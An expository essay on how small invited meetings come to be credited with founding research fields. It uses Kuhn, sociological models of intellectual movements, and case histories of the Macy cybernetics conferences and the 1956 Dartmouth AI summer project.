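# How small workshops succeed or fail at founding new technical research fields

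## What counts as founding a field

Research fields usually form slowly. People in different places take up related problems, find one another, train students, and after some decades have their own journals and university posts. But the members of some fields trace the whole enterprise to one small meeting and celebrate its anniversaries.

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the best-known case. Dartmouth College's *The Research Conference Where AI Began* calls a 1956 summer gathering at the college "the birth of this field of research", and *AI Turns Fifty* (Cordeschi, 2007) reports that opinion on that official date is unanimous. But John McCarthy, the mathematician who had the idea for the gathering, recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) that the participants did no real joint work and wrote no report.

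In January 1951, five years before Dartmouth, a much larger conference met in Paris on a similar subject, the relation between computing machines and human thinking. It ran for six days, with 38 presentations and about 270 participants, more than 60 of them from abroad. *A Meeting that Missed its Mark* (Carpenter, 2018) lists most of Europe's computing pioneers among the participants, along with neurologists and the leading figures of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The Rockefeller Foundation supported both meetings, but hardly anyone outside France remembers the one in Paris.

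Carpenter offers some guesses about why the conference was forgotten. The speakers missed the importance of the stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in memory and so can switch from one task to any other. Alan Turing, who had published his essay on machine intelligence a few months earlier, stayed away. Many participants probably struggled with the language, and the organisers had mixed engineering and brain science when neither was far along. Herbert Bruderer, a historian of computing, adds in Communications of the ACM that the proceedings exist only in French. The six-day conference did little for AI, but Carpenter also reports the historian Pierre Mounier-Kuhn's opinion that it helped bring numerical analysis (the design of methods for calculating by machine) into French universities and was the first meeting of what became the French computing community.

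A good written record also doesn't settle which meeting gets credit for founding a field. In November 1958, McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, who had both been at Dartmouth, gave papers at a four-day symposium at Britain's National Physical Laboratory. The Science Museum Group holds a copy of the proceedings, which open with Minsky's paper on "methods of artificial intelligence". Dartmouth is still credited as the field's beginning, although it produced no proceedings.

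### Signs of a lasting field

A founding workshop, as the term is used from here on, is a meeting of roughly 10 to 150 invited people that others later credit with starting a field. (Paris was too big to qualify, though it makes a useful contrast.) The credit can be wrong, so the field itself needs a test that does not rely on anybody's account of its origins. An outsider can look for these signs:

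- practitioners use a common name for what they do;
- people who were not at the meeting work on problems that come from it;
- there is a recurring conference or a journal;
- universities, laboratories or institutes pay people to do the research and train doctoral students in it;
- some funder has a regular budget for it.

The seven cases in the following sections are each checked for these signs about ten and twenty years after the meeting. Ten years is enough for a first group of students to finish doctorates and look for jobs. After twenty, many founders have moved on, and the work continues only if other people want to do it. None of the signs shows that a field's theories are true or its products useful.

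Institutions can be misleading signs of a new field. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn observed that specialist journals, societies and a place in the curriculum usually appeared when a group first agreed on the foundations of its work. He limited this observation to the period before these institutions "acquired a prestige of their own". Since then, a group can start a journal because fields are expected to have one. Kuhn also excepted medicine, technology and law, which exist to meet a need outside science and can organise themselves around that need without agreeing on theory.

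### Research before a paradigm

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn used "paradigm" for an achievement that draws a lasting group of researchers away from rival approaches and leaves them plenty of problems to solve. Before a science has a paradigm, he wrote, competing schools divide the subject. Each starts from different assumptions and treats as central the phenomena its own theory explains best.

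Writers on optics before Newton had no common body of belief they could take for granted. Some took light to be particles given off by bodies, others a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and others an interaction of the medium with something the eye emits. Each writer therefore had to build the subject again from the bottom, and wrote as much for rival schools as about nature. Kuhn thought these people were scientists, but that their combined output was "something less than science".

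The study of electricity shows how such a period can end. In the first half of the eighteenth century, some experimenters treated attraction and friction as the basic electrical effects and explained repulsion as a mechanical rebound. Others treated attraction and repulsion as equally basic. Neither group could explain much about conduction. A third group started from conduction and thought of electricity as a fluid, but had trouble explaining attraction and repulsion. Thinking of it as a fluid led several of them to try bottling it, and in the early 1740s at least two independently invented the Leyden jar, a device that stores charge. Benjamin Franklin then worked out how the jar behaved. His success did more than any other argument to win the next generation over to his theory, even though the theory never quite explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Afterwards, electricians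 could stop arguing about fundamentals and build special equipment for narrow questions.

The dispute ended without a conference or a compromise among the schools. One school stubbornly kept to its own approach and solved a puzzle, and other people found the solution worth copying. This single episode proves nothing general about meetings, but it does suggest being wary of any workshop whose main aim is to get everyone to agree on definitions.

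Critics complained that Kuhn used "paradigm" loosely, and one sympathetic reader counted at least twenty-two senses. In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn cut them to two. In the broad sense, a paradigm is everything the members of a scientific community share: their formulas, the models they think with, their values, such as accuracy and simplicity, and their standard solved problems. In the narrow sense, it is only the solved problems, which he renamed exemplars.

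Kuhn thought the narrow sense was the deeper one because of how students learn physics. Students can know Newton's second law, *f = ma*, without knowing how to use it. For a body in free fall it becomes *mg = m d²s/dt²*, where *s* is the distance fallen. For a simple pendulum of length *l* at angle *θ* it becomes *mg sin θ = −ml d²θ/dt²*. For a gyroscope, the resemblance to *f = ma* is hard to see. Students who have understood a whole chapter still get stuck on the exercises at the end, until they see that a new problem is like one they have already done. Researchers work in the same way. Galileo saw a ball rolling down one slope and up another as a kind of pendulum, and Huygens then worked out how a solid body swings by treating it as many small pendulums joined together.

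Workshop participants can write down shared commitments in an afternoon, but someone has to solve a problem to produce an exemplar. Two useful questions about each founding workshop are whether a participant brought such a solution or found one soon after, and whether people outside the group could learn to use it.

In the postscript, Kuhn also says that the early schools have paradigms too, a correction that people who call their own research "pre-paradigmatic" tend to skip. As a science matures, the kind of paradigm changes. The later kind identifies hard puzzles, gives clues to solving them, and nearly guarantees that a clever person who works at them will succeed. "Pre-paradigmatic" therefore describes research whose practitioners do not yet share basic concepts, methods or standards of progress, though separate groups among them may each have all three. Researchers in AI alignment, who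 try to make AI systems pursue the goals that their designers or users intend, disagree over whether the word fits them. The agreement a field needs can be narrower than it looks. Chemists in the early nineteenth century all used constant proportions and combining weights while disagreeing, sometimes fiercely, over whether atoms existed.

### Movements, money and places to recruit

Kuhn said little about who pays for the equipment or hires the students. The sociologists Frickel and Gross (2005) address these questions in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*. They define a scientific/intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme against resistance from other scholars, and offer four propositions about when such a movement succeeds.

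A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status people are unhappy with the main tendencies of their subject. It is more likely to succeed when it can obtain research money, jobs, prestige, and access to rare equipment or data. It also does better when it has more "micromobilization contexts", which are laboratories, departments, conferences and retreats where members have sustained contact with possible recruits. Its members also have to frame their ideas to address what people in the surrounding fields already care about.

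A founding workshop belongs mainly under recruitment, which depends on sustained contact, and a week in a conference centre does not provide that on its own. The Paris meeting had eminent speakers and foundation money but, on this theory, seems to have lacked anywhere for participants to continue the conversation afterwards.

In the interview *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014), Frickel says that new ideas are necessary but not enough, and that the ideas that win are those whose champions build networks and alliances. Kuhn, by contrast, thought researchers were persuaded mostly by Franklin's account of the Leyden jar. The two positions are compatible if an exemplar like Franklin's helps attract allies and money.

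The propositions are meant as a starting point and are drawn from cases, not from a systematic survey. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements*, a post on the blog Understanding Society, objects that they state general conditions for success but only sketch the mechanisms that would produce it. The proposition about resources has a further problem. Money helps a movement grow, but a growing movement also attracts money, so finding the two together does not show which came first. The theory also assumes an orthodoxy to push against, but some workshops deal with a subject that no field has claimed yet, where indifference is a greater danger than resistance.

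### From loose network to specialty

Nicholas Mullins, another sociologist, tried to describe the steps in between. His example in *The development of a scientific specialty* (1972) was the phage group, a circle of researchers who studied bacteriophages (viruses that attack bacteria) to find out what genes are. His model, as described in Harvey's *Social Research Glossary* (2012), tracks four kinds of tie between scientists: talking seriously about current work, writing papers together, training students, and sharing a laboratory.

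In the first stage of Mullins's model, two or more established scientists have come to see a problem in a new way but may not know each other. He called this the normal stage, which is confusing because it is closer to Kuhn's pre-paradigm period than to Kuhn's "normal science". In the network stage, pairs and groups of three are in regular touch and begin to recruit. The group needs some research success at this point to go further, and after one it often writes a statement of its programme. It becomes a cluster when people gather at one or a few institutions, typically three or more researchers with doctorates plus their students, and both they and outsiders have a name for the group. It becomes a specialty once there is a regular way to train people and hire them into posts that belong to it. By then the students have scattered to other universities and much of the old fellowship has gone.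 To get this far, a group needs a programme, an organiser, money and a place to train students, and most groups fail.

The phage group went through all the stages. Max Delbrück, a physicist who had turned to heredity, saw in the early 1940s that graduate students would ordinarily arrive too slowly to keep up the momentum of his first results with Salvador Luria. He therefore started a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, on Long Island, which he, Luria and Alfred Hershey used from 1946 to recruit systematically. More than 40 per cent of the group were physicists. Turnover was high and most of the earliest members drifted away, but this did not matter much because the course kept bringing in new ones. Edgar and Wood point out in *Genetics and Development at the Threshold of Life* that many of the leading molecular biologists of the next decades passed through Delbrück's laboratory at Caltech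 as students or postdoctoral fellows.

In Mullins's terms, a single workshop can turn scattered people into a network. The phage workers became a cluster because their course ran again the next summer and its graduates had a laboratory where they could go.

Harvey severely criticises Mullins's model. He argues that Mullins defined the group with hindsight, that the stages are flexible enough to fit almost any history, and that Mullins got the history of Chicago sociology seriously wrong when he applied them to it. The model also makes growth look more natural than it was, since Delbrück and a few other physicists had decided as early as 1933–34 to move into biology. The phage group was also only part of molecular biology. *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology* describes it as one of several centres in a post-war international network, alongside a Medical Research Council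 unit that studied the structure of biological molecules. The stages are still useful for describing how far a group has got, but much less useful for explaining why it got there.

### Two difficulties with the evidence

Kuhn asked how anyone could have identified the phage group before it was famous. He suggested looking at attendance at special conferences, the circulation of draft papers, letters and citations, and expected to find communities of about a hundred people. Hardly anyone does this for groups that failed. Historians therefore select on the outcome. They study the meetings that worked and assume that what those meetings have in common caused their success.

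Studies of famous meetings show what share of successful workshops, meaning those followed by a lasting field, had some feature such as foundation money. Someone planning a workshop wants to compare the chances of success with and without that feature. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 workshops in 1,000 found fields and that 9 of those 10 had foundation money. If 900 of the 1,000 had it, the success rate is 1 per cent with money (9 in 900) and 1 per cent without (1 in 100), so the money made no difference. If only 200 had it, the rates are 4.5 per cent (9 in 200) and about 0.1 per cent (1 in 800). Someone who studied only the 10 successes could not tell which case was true.

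Frickel and Gross saw the problem and included failed movements among their illustrations. That helps, but a failure has to be fairly prominent to get into the literature. Paris, for example, left 570 pages of proceedings. Frickel later said that case studies alone reveal little about the wider conditions in which movements rise and fall, and that he had not yet worked out how to collect data on movements systematically. The seven cases that follow have the same weakness, since most are well known because something came of them. They can rule out a claim that some feature is always necessary or always enough, but they cannot be used to estimate the odds of success.

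The other difficulty is telling whether a meeting caused a field or marked one already under way. McCarthy credited the first continuous work on AI, which he dated to 1954, to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who came to Dartmouth with a working program. If they would have continued without the workshop, some of what followed it would have happened anyway. Institutions also have reasons to prefer the claim that a meeting caused a field. Hertog writes in Dartmouth's alumni magazine that the workshop "failed to deliver", but also describes the college's plans to celebrate the workshop's seventieth anniversary.

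We can't observe what would have happened without the 1956 workshop, but it is more likely to have been a cause if participants changed what they worked on afterwards, if outsiders took up problems first posed there, or if a funder or university acted because of it. It is less likely to have been one if the same people continued the same work, or if unconnected groups were reaching the same point at the same time. A meeting may also account for some signs of a field but not others. It can, for example, give a subject its name without contributing to its methods. Kuhn doubted that "When was oxygen discovered?" was a sensible question, because the discovery was a drawn-out process with no single date, and the founding dates of fields probably deserve some of the same doubt.

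## The Macy conferences on cybernetics, 1946–1953

Several of the people behind the ten Macy conferences, where the story of cybernetics usually begins, had already heard the field's main idea at a smaller meeting in May 1942. The Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation, a medical charity, held the conferences between 1946 and 1953. Its medical director, Frank Fremont-Smith, had called the 1942 meeting, titled "Cerebral Inhibition", to discuss hypnosis and conditioned reflexes. According to the American Society for Cybernetics' *The Coalescence of Cybernetics*, the planned talks went well, but Arturo Rosenblueth, a Mexican physiologist, excited everyone with an account of goal-directed behaviour in machines and animals. He had worked it out with the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow. The anthropologist Margaret Mead later said she was so absorbed that she didn't notice she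 had broken a tooth.

The other listeners included another anthropologist, Gregory Bateson; the psychiatrists Warren McCulloch and Lawrence Kubie; and Lawrence Frank, a former executive of the foundation with a long interest in child development. The war separated them, but all of them later became regular members of the Macy group.

### Feedback and the 1943 papers

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow published *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* in 1943. Teleology means explaining something by the goal it serves. Scientists distrusted it because a goal lies in the future and a cause has to come before its effect. The three men answered that a system can pursue a goal by measuring how far off it is and acting to reduce the gap. The gap exists in the present, so the cause still comes before the effect. Engineers call this negative feedback, "negative" because the correction opposes the error.

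A heated room shows how much feedback can do. Suppose the room cools by 0.1 degrees an hour for every degree by which it is warmer than the air outside. When it is 5°C outside, a heater that always adds 1.5 degrees an hour will hold the room at 20°C. If the air outside falls to −5°C, the same heater can hold only 10°C. Now let a thermostat set the heater's output to 0.9 degrees an hour for every degree the room is below 20°C. The room settles where heating equals cooling:

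0.9(20 − *T*) = 0.1(*T* − *T*₀)

Here *T* is the room temperature and *T*₀ the outside temperature. The room settles at 18.5°C when it is 5°C outside and at 17.5°C when it is −5°C. The room cooled by ten degrees with the fixed heater but by only one with the thermostat, which required no weather forecast.

Feedback can also go wrong, as Wiener and Bigelow had reason to know from their work on aiming anti-aircraft guns. Suppose a gun points 8 degrees to the right of its target. If the motor keeps turning it back by half the measured error, the error shrinks to 4 degrees, then 2, then 1. If the motor instead keeps turning it back by two and a half times the error, the gun swings to 12 degrees left, then 18 right, then 27 left. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) describes the same fault in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that coordinates movement. When such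 a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth.

In this case, a fault that engineers knew from machines explained a symptom that neurologists saw in patients, so people in other subjects understandably wanted to try the same thing. Physiologists already had the idea of homeostasis, the body's way of keeping its temperature and chemistry steady. Bateson and Mead studied how people in a society respond to one another's behaviour, which is also a circular process. If one set of terms covered all of this, a physiologist, an engineer and an anthropologist could work on the same problem.

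McCulloch and Walter Pitts, a young logician, also published *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* in 1943. They imagined a simplified neuron that fires only when enough of its inputs do. A neuron with two inputs that needs both of them computes "A and B". If it needs only one, it computes "A or B", and an input that blocks firing gives "not". Networks of such neurons can evaluate any statement in propositional logic, and a signal travelling round a loop can serve as a memory. Readers could copy and extend this construction, which made it closer to one of Kuhn's exemplars than the general argument about purpose was. The mathematician John von Neumann borrowed the paper's notation in 1945 to describe a stored-program computer, a year before the first Macy conference.

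### Two days of talk

Kate Macy Ladd endowed the Macy Foundation in 1930 to advance medicine, and Fremont-Smith thought medicine suffered because its specialists did not talk to one another. The foundation ran about 160 conferences between 1941 and 1960, on subjects as far apart as ageing and blood clotting. Hardly any are remembered as the start of a field, so Fremont-Smith's way of running a meeting can't have been enough to found one.

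Bateson and McCulloch both pressed him to follow up the 1942 meeting. He first planned to invite biologists, neurophysiologists and mathematicians, then accepted Bateson's advice to add social scientists. About twenty core members met at the Beekman Hotel in New York in March 1946, with McCulloch in the chair. The group then met for two days at a time, twice a year at first and later once a year. More than forty guests joined them over the series, most for a single conference. Claude Shannon, who created information theory at Bell Telephone Laboratories, came to three. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who became one of the best-known cyberneticians, came to one.

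Participants gave papers, but Fremont-Smith cared more about the discussion, and he opened each conference with a reminder that the new ideas needed a common vocabulary. According to the American Society for Cybernetics' *The Macy Conferences*, the first conference began with von Neumann on computers and the neurophysiologist Rafael Lorente de Nó on the nervous system. Wiener then described self-regulating machines, and Bateson asked whether a computer could learn, or learn to learn. Wiener and von Neumann claimed that their theories would help economics and political science, but no economists or political scientists ever attended.

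Attempts to record the early meetings mostly failed. Mead took notes in a private shorthand that nobody else can read, and McCulloch circulated a summary after the third conference. Proper proceedings began with the sixth conference, in 1949. The group chose a newcomer, the Austrian physicist Heinz von Foerster, to edit them, supposedly so that he could practise his English. He found the conference title, "Circular Causal and Feedback Mechanisms in Biological and Social Systems", cumbersome and proposed replacing it with *Cybernetics*, the title of Wiener's 1948 book. The others agreed enthusiastically, and Wiener left the room to hide his tears.

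Pias's *Cybernetics* reprints the proceedings, which for 1949 include papers on the "psychological moment" in perception, neurosis, a quantum-mechanical theory of memory, and artificial aids for people who have lost a sense. It is hard to name a problem that all four speakers were trying to solve.

Max Delbrück, whose summer course on viruses was then building up molecular biology, came to the fifth conference in 1948. Von Neumann had wanted a geneticist in the group, and the others expected Delbrück to join. He never returned, and later called the meeting "vacuous in the extreme and positively inane". He said this many years later, and the organisers had given a whole day of that conference to language. Even so, the comparison with his own course is useful, because its graduates had a laboratory to go on to, while the established scholars invited to the Macy conferences talked and then went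 home.

### What counts as information

The members kept trying to agree on definitions. At the second conference they discussed "field" and "Gestalt", two terms from a school of psychology that studies how people perceive whole patterns. They disagreed about both and postponed the discussion until Wolfgang Köhler, one of the school's founders, could explain them in person. When he came in October 1947, McCulloch and Pitts attacked his theory for lacking evidence, and Molly Harrower, a psychologist who had looked forward to his talk, threatened to resign. The members also discussed in 1946 whether the brain is "analog" or "digital", and the question was still frustrating people in 1950.

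The longest-lived of these arguments was over "information". Shannon's theory measures the information in a message by how unlikely the message was. If message *i* has probability *pᵢ*, it carries −log₂ *pᵢ* bits, and the average over all possible messages is

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

In a place where it rains one day in eight, the report "rain" carries 3 bits and the report "dry" carries about 0.19, for an average of about 0.54 bits a day. A fair coin toss, which is harder to predict, gives exactly 1 bit. The calculation does not depend on what the message means. Shannon had written in 1948 that meaning was irrelevant to the engineering problem of transmitting a message.

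In March 1950 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider told the group how badly speech can be distorted before listeners stop understanding it, and the discussion wandered to tone of voice and the speech of parrots. Shannon spoke next, on how redundant printed English is, meaning how far the letters already on the page let a reader predict the next one. Many people in the room wanted a theory of what listeners understand, which Shannon's measure was never meant to be.

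A year later the British physicist Donald MacKay tried to bring meaning into information theory. He asked how a message changes what the receiver is ready to do, an approach he developed over the next two decades. Suppose two drivers hear on the radio that a bridge is closed, and both had thought this equally unlikely. On Shannon's measure they receive the same number of bits. But one was about to cross the bridge and now has to plan a new route, while the other was driving away from it. MacKay wanted a theory that could account for this difference.

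MacKay's talk started an argument about whether meaning is part of information. The objection to including it was practical as well as philosophical. An engineer can estimate how often each letter occurs and calculate how fast a noisy line can carry text with almost no errors. To apply MacKay's idea, someone would have to describe everything the receiver was prepared to do before and after the message, and nobody knew how to measure that. At the same conference, Herbert Birch, who studied animal communication, said that "true communication" involves intention and anticipation. Rosenblueth and Bigelow objected that such words were too vague for science.

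At the conferences, those who left meaning out of their definition of information generally prevailed, but nobody refuted MacKay, and the two sides stopped needing to agree. By February 1953, two months before the last Macy conference, information theorists had a journal. dblp's *Transactions of the IRE Professional Group on Information Theory, Volume 1, 1953* lists a paper by Shannon and one by MacKay on terminology. Engineers went on to design better codes using Shannon's theory, which set a limit on how good a code could be. MacKay was still working on information as people use it when he collected his papers in *Information, Mechanism and Meaning* in 1969.

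Von Neumann sent a message to the sixth conference arguing that the brain has too few neurons to do what it does if neurons are as simple as McCulloch and Pitts supposed. This pleased the physiologists, but Pitts ended the debate on the spot by showing that von Neumann's calculation was wrong. The members could settle a question when they agreed on what would count as an answer, but they had no such agreement on most of their questions.

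By the tenth conference, in April 1953, the participants were tired. Hans-Lukas Teuber, a psychologist and one of the assistant editors, thought the discussion so thin that he threatened to resign if anyone published it, and the last volume contains only the papers. When McCulloch wrote up what the group had agreed on in seven years, the most notable agreement he could find was that they had got to know one another better and learned "to fight fair in our shirt sleeves".

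### Laboratories and societies

Von Foerster did more than anyone to turn the conferences into an institution. He spent a sabbatical year with Rosenblueth and McCulloch, and in 1958 founded the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois. *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States* (Umpleby, 2008) calls it the country's leading centre for cybernetics in the 1960s and early 1970s. Umpleby was an insider who took a doctorate at Illinois and later became president of the American Society for Cybernetics. The laboratory trained students, had regular visitors from abroad, and attracted Ashby from England.

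In 1963, ten years after the last conference, cybernetics was a well-known name and had one strong American laboratory, but it had no American society or journal. A congress in Belgium had led to an international association in 1957. Members of a Washington lunch club, including people from the Central Intelligence Agency, the Atomic Energy Commission and IBM, founded an American society in 1964, for reasons that had little to do with the Macy group. The Soviet government was funding cybernetics generously in the hope that it would help run a planned economy, and some officials in Washington had begun to worry about a "cybernetics gap". A National Science Foundation grant helped the society start the *Journal of Cybernetics*.

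By 1973, twenty years after the last conference, cybernetics had nearly every sign of a research field in some form, but most were fragile. The American Society for Cybernetics soon lost its journal in a dispute with the publisher, who kept the journal going and printed mostly engineering papers. The society held no meetings in the late 1970s, and for a few years it had a rival organisation in Philadelphia. It usually had fewer than 400 members. American universities set up a few cybernetics programmes, but these tended to close when their founders retired or died.

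In 1974 von Foerster gave the name "second-order cybernetics" to the study of systems that include the person observing them. An engineer can describe a thermostat from outside, but a therapist describing a family, or a sociologist describing a society, is part of the system and changes it. The Macy group had discussed this problem only once, in 1949, when Kubie said that a psychoanalyst affects the patient and Wiener compared this with measurement in physics. In 1987 the cybernetics society decided to concentrate almost entirely on second-order cybernetics, and membership fell to about a hundred, though Umpleby reports strong interest in Europe.

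Family therapists took up both kinds of idea. Suppose a father nags because his son withdraws, and the son withdraws because his father nags. A therapist who thinks in terms of feedback will look for a way to interrupt the loop instead of asking who started it. Bateson's work was one source of this approach, and von Foerster later discussed second-order ideas with therapists in Palo Alto, California.

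### Why no American discipline formed

Mead gave her answer at the society's first conference, in the late 1960s. She said that she and the others had expected to use the new language for real interdisciplinary research, but "the whole thing fragmented". Umpleby suspects that it never came together, because people stayed in their home disciplines and never agreed on fundamentals. He cites Eric Dent, who argued in a doctoral thesis that each of the systems sciences departed from classical science in a different way. One group might concentrate on self-organisation and another on the role of the observer, so each developed its own vocabulary and methods.

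Steve Heims, a physicist turned historian, ran into the same difficulty when he wrote *The Cybernetics Group* (1991), a history of the conferences that focuses on the social scientists. He first read the members' publications as contributions to progress in their own subjects, but he could not make the book coherent that way and put it aside for some years. Much of the social science also did not convince him as science, and some of it seemed to him to have "only a thin scientific veneer". He could finish the book only when he made the conversations themselves his subject and looked at how elite groups decide what is worth funding and publishing. His experience is only indirect evidence that the members lacked a shared research programme, because he deliberately left the engineers, biologists and mathematicians in the background.

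*A Coming of (Information) Age Story*, a review of Ronald Kline's history *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015), summarizes Kline's contrast between Shannon and Wiener. Both treated messages statistically, but Shannon encoded signals so that they would survive noise, while Wiener filtered noise out of signals to predict how they would continue. Shannon also avoided large claims about the brain, while Wiener's followers offered a framework for understanding every possible machine. In Kline's account, engineers kept improving control and communication systems after the 1950s but mostly stopped calling the work cybernetics.

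The word "cybernetics" had become somewhat embarrassing by then. *Information, cybernetics and the second industrial revolution* summarises Kline's book as describing a "cybernetics craze" in the 1950s and a decline in the 1960s. At the seventh conference, in 1950, the physiologist Ralph Gerard had complained of inflated claims and magazine publicity, and warned against mathematical models that nobody could test. Two years later Bigelow told the social scientists that they had become too fascinated by mathematics.

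Wiener's break with McCulloch in the early 1950s can't explain why the group was struggling, because its members had already failed to agree on basic terms for four years while Wiener was still coming. The break may have made a recovery less likely, though. Neither Wiener nor von Neumann came to any of the last three conferences, so the group was without its most famous member, and the people best placed to do mathematical work on the brain were divided.

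The Mansfield Amendment, which stopped the military from paying for research without a military purpose, cut the Illinois laboratory's funding in the early 1970s. Von Foerster retired in 1976, and no other American centre took the laboratory's place. The cut helps explain why cybernetics lost its best training ground, but it also came too late to explain why so few universities had set up programmes in the previous twenty years. Umpleby thinks established departments often felt threatened by a subject that crossed their boundaries. The two explanations fit together, because a department with permanent posts might have survived the loss of a grant, while the laboratory depended on von Foerster and had little other support.

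Some of the people who might have filled such posts went into artificial intelligence instead. Umpleby dates the split to the 1956 Dartmouth meeting, whose organiser John McCarthy chose the new name partly to avoid association with cybernetics. Afterwards, researchers who wanted to understand the brain had little contact with those who wanted to write useful programs. The programmers had a narrower subject and could show each other working programs. Cybernetics offered a way of looking at almost anything, which made it hard to say what a student should learn to do first.

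The lack of a shared method is the best supported of these explanations, because the problem was already present at the conferences, before the craze, the break or the cuts. The evidence isn't conclusive, because other broad subjects have become university departments and historians have mostly studied cybernetics without comparing it to similar movements.

### The case that it succeeded

University departments may be the wrong measure of cybernetics' success. *Cybernetics and the human sciences* (2020) argues that Wiener's movement supplied vocabulary and hardware to developments across the early digital era. Herbert Simon, George Miller, Karl Deutsch and Talcott Parsons built cybernetic models in economics, psychology, political science and sociology. "Feedback" is now an everyday word. Artificial neural networks descend from the McCulloch–Pitts neuron, though unlike the 1943 versions,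 today's learn from data. On this view, cybernetics disappeared because other fields absorbed the parts that were useful to them.

This is convincing as a claim about the ideas, but the conferences themselves deserve less of the credit. Engineers had been analysing feedback for a couple of decades before 1946, von Neumann was already using the McCulloch–Pitts neuron, and Shannon developed information theory elsewhere. Whitaker (2003), in *The Macy Conferences*, goes further and argues that, apart from the name and some talk of information theory, the ten conferences added almost nothing to what Rosenblueth had told the 1942 meeting. He writes that the mathematicians and psychologists who attended remained in their own disciplines.

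Whitaker slightly overstates this. Alex Bavelas, a psychologist who studied small groups, moved from Gestalt ideas towards precise experiments on communication while attending the conferences. Parsons met the group at a special session for sociologists in September 1946, which the foundation arranged at a core member's request. Von Foerster came as a guest with a paper on memory and then spent his career on cybernetics. The conferences did most for people like these, who would otherwise probably have met the ideas later or not at all. It is hard to find anything in control engineering or computing that depended on them.

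Being absorbed also had a drawback. Umpleby complains that without programmes to teach the older work, people tend to reinvent it. His example is the complex-systems researchers at the Santa Fe Institute, who rarely cite cybernetics.

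## The Dartmouth summer project on artificial intelligence, 1956

By 1955 cybernetics was famous but its followers shared no method, and John McCarthy, a young assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth College, wanted to work on the narrower subject of making machines behave intelligently. In 1952 he and Claude Shannon had started inviting papers for a book on related mathematics. Shannon thought any title that mentioned machine intelligence would sound arrogant, so they called the book *Automata Studies*. McCarthy found many of the papers pedestrian, and few had much to do with intelligence. For his next project he wanted to "nail the flag to the mast", as he put it in *The Dartmouth Conference*, so he called it "artificial intelligence". He vaguely remembered coming across the phrase before, but nobody has found the source.

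The name also set the project apart from automata theory and cybernetics. Grace Solomonoff, in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, reports that McCarthy thought automata theory too narrow and cybernetics too attached to analog feedback. He also didn't want to have to either accept Norbert Wiener as a guru or argue with him. Her history relies mostly on the notes of two participants. Her husband Ray worked for a research company in New York, and Trenchard More was a student whom Nathaniel Rochester of IBM sent in his place for three weeks.

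### The proposal

McCarthy spent the summer of 1955 in Rochester's department at IBM, and the two recruited Shannon and Marvin Minsky, a research fellow at Harvard, to join them in seeking funding. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) asked the Rockefeller Foundation to support ten men for two months. The group would start from the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence, including learning, precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The conjecture was broad enough that both someone who wanted to copy the brain and a logician with no interest in brains could accept it.

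The organisers listed seven topics:

1. **Automatic computers.** The machines of the day were slow, but the organisers thought the main obstacle was that nobody could write programs that made full use of them.
2. **Language.** They guessed that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules, and wanted to program a computer to do the same.
3. **Neuron nets.** How could someone arrange simulated neurons so that they form concepts?
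4. **The size of a calculation.** A computer can solve some problems by trying every possible answer in order, which is hopelessly slow. To do better, researchers would need a way to measure how much work a problem takes.
5. **Self-improvement.** A truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself.
6. **Abstractions.** How could a machine form them from sensory and other data?
7. **Randomness and creativity.** Perhaps imaginative thinking is competent thinking plus some randomness, with intuition to guide it.

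The proposal gave each topic a short paragraph and no test of success. The four organisers also planned to work on different problems. Shannon wanted to study reliable computing with unreliable parts, and brain models that begin in very simple environments. Minsky wanted a machine that builds a model of its surroundings and tries out actions in the model before taking them. Rochester wanted to use randomness to get originality out of a computer, and McCarthy wanted an artificial language that, like English, could express guesses and refer to itself. Minsky nevertheless wrote to the other three in March 1956 that by the time the project started they would have "an unprecedented agreement on philosophical and language matters" and would waste little time on such trivialities.

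The budget came to $13,500. More than half was for salaries of $1,200 each for six academics, and the rest was for two graduate students, travel, rent, a secretary and smaller costs. The listed items add up to only $13,000. Bell Laboratories and IBM were expected to pay their own people. McCarthy later remembered asking for $15,000, and Hertog gives the total as $14,000.

The foundation had already funded some of Wiener's work on cybernetics, but its officers were wary of this project. Penn (2023), in *Animo nullius*, quotes their files. Warren Weaver, who ran the natural-science division, referred McCarthy to Robert Morison, the director of biological and medical research, and told Morison privately that he was "very doubtful" the foundation should do anything. Morison thought mathematical theories of the brain were still "pre-Newtonian" and questioned whether a seminar was the right way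 to make discoveries. He urged the organisers to invite psychologists, including Hans-Lukas Teuber from the Macy conferences, to keep the group from "speculating too wildly on how the brain might work". Penn reports that no psychologists took part.

Morison offered $7,500 for five weeks. In a November 1955 letter quoted by the Rockefeller Archive Center, he called this "a modest gamble for exploring a new approach". His doubts were sensible, since he had noticed that the subject still had no shared framework and guessed correctly that a summer of discussion would not produce one.

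### The summer

In May 1956 McCarthy sent Morison a list of eleven participants. Six were to stay for the whole period, three for four weeks, and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon for two. Donald MacKay and John Holland, two of the six, never came. Only McCarthy and Ray Solomonoff stayed throughout, from about 18 June to 17 August. Minsky stayed for nearly all of it, but More's attendance register for the week of 16 July lists only McCarthy, Solomonoff, More himself and Tom Etter.

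The group had the top floor of the mathematics department. Between three and about eight people came to each daily session, where one of them usually led a discussion of his own work. Rauner Library (2026), which holds Dartmouth's special collections, describes the summer as "more of a rolling series of talks and meetings" than a conference. Solomonoff listed twenty people who came at some point, but many stayed for a day or less.

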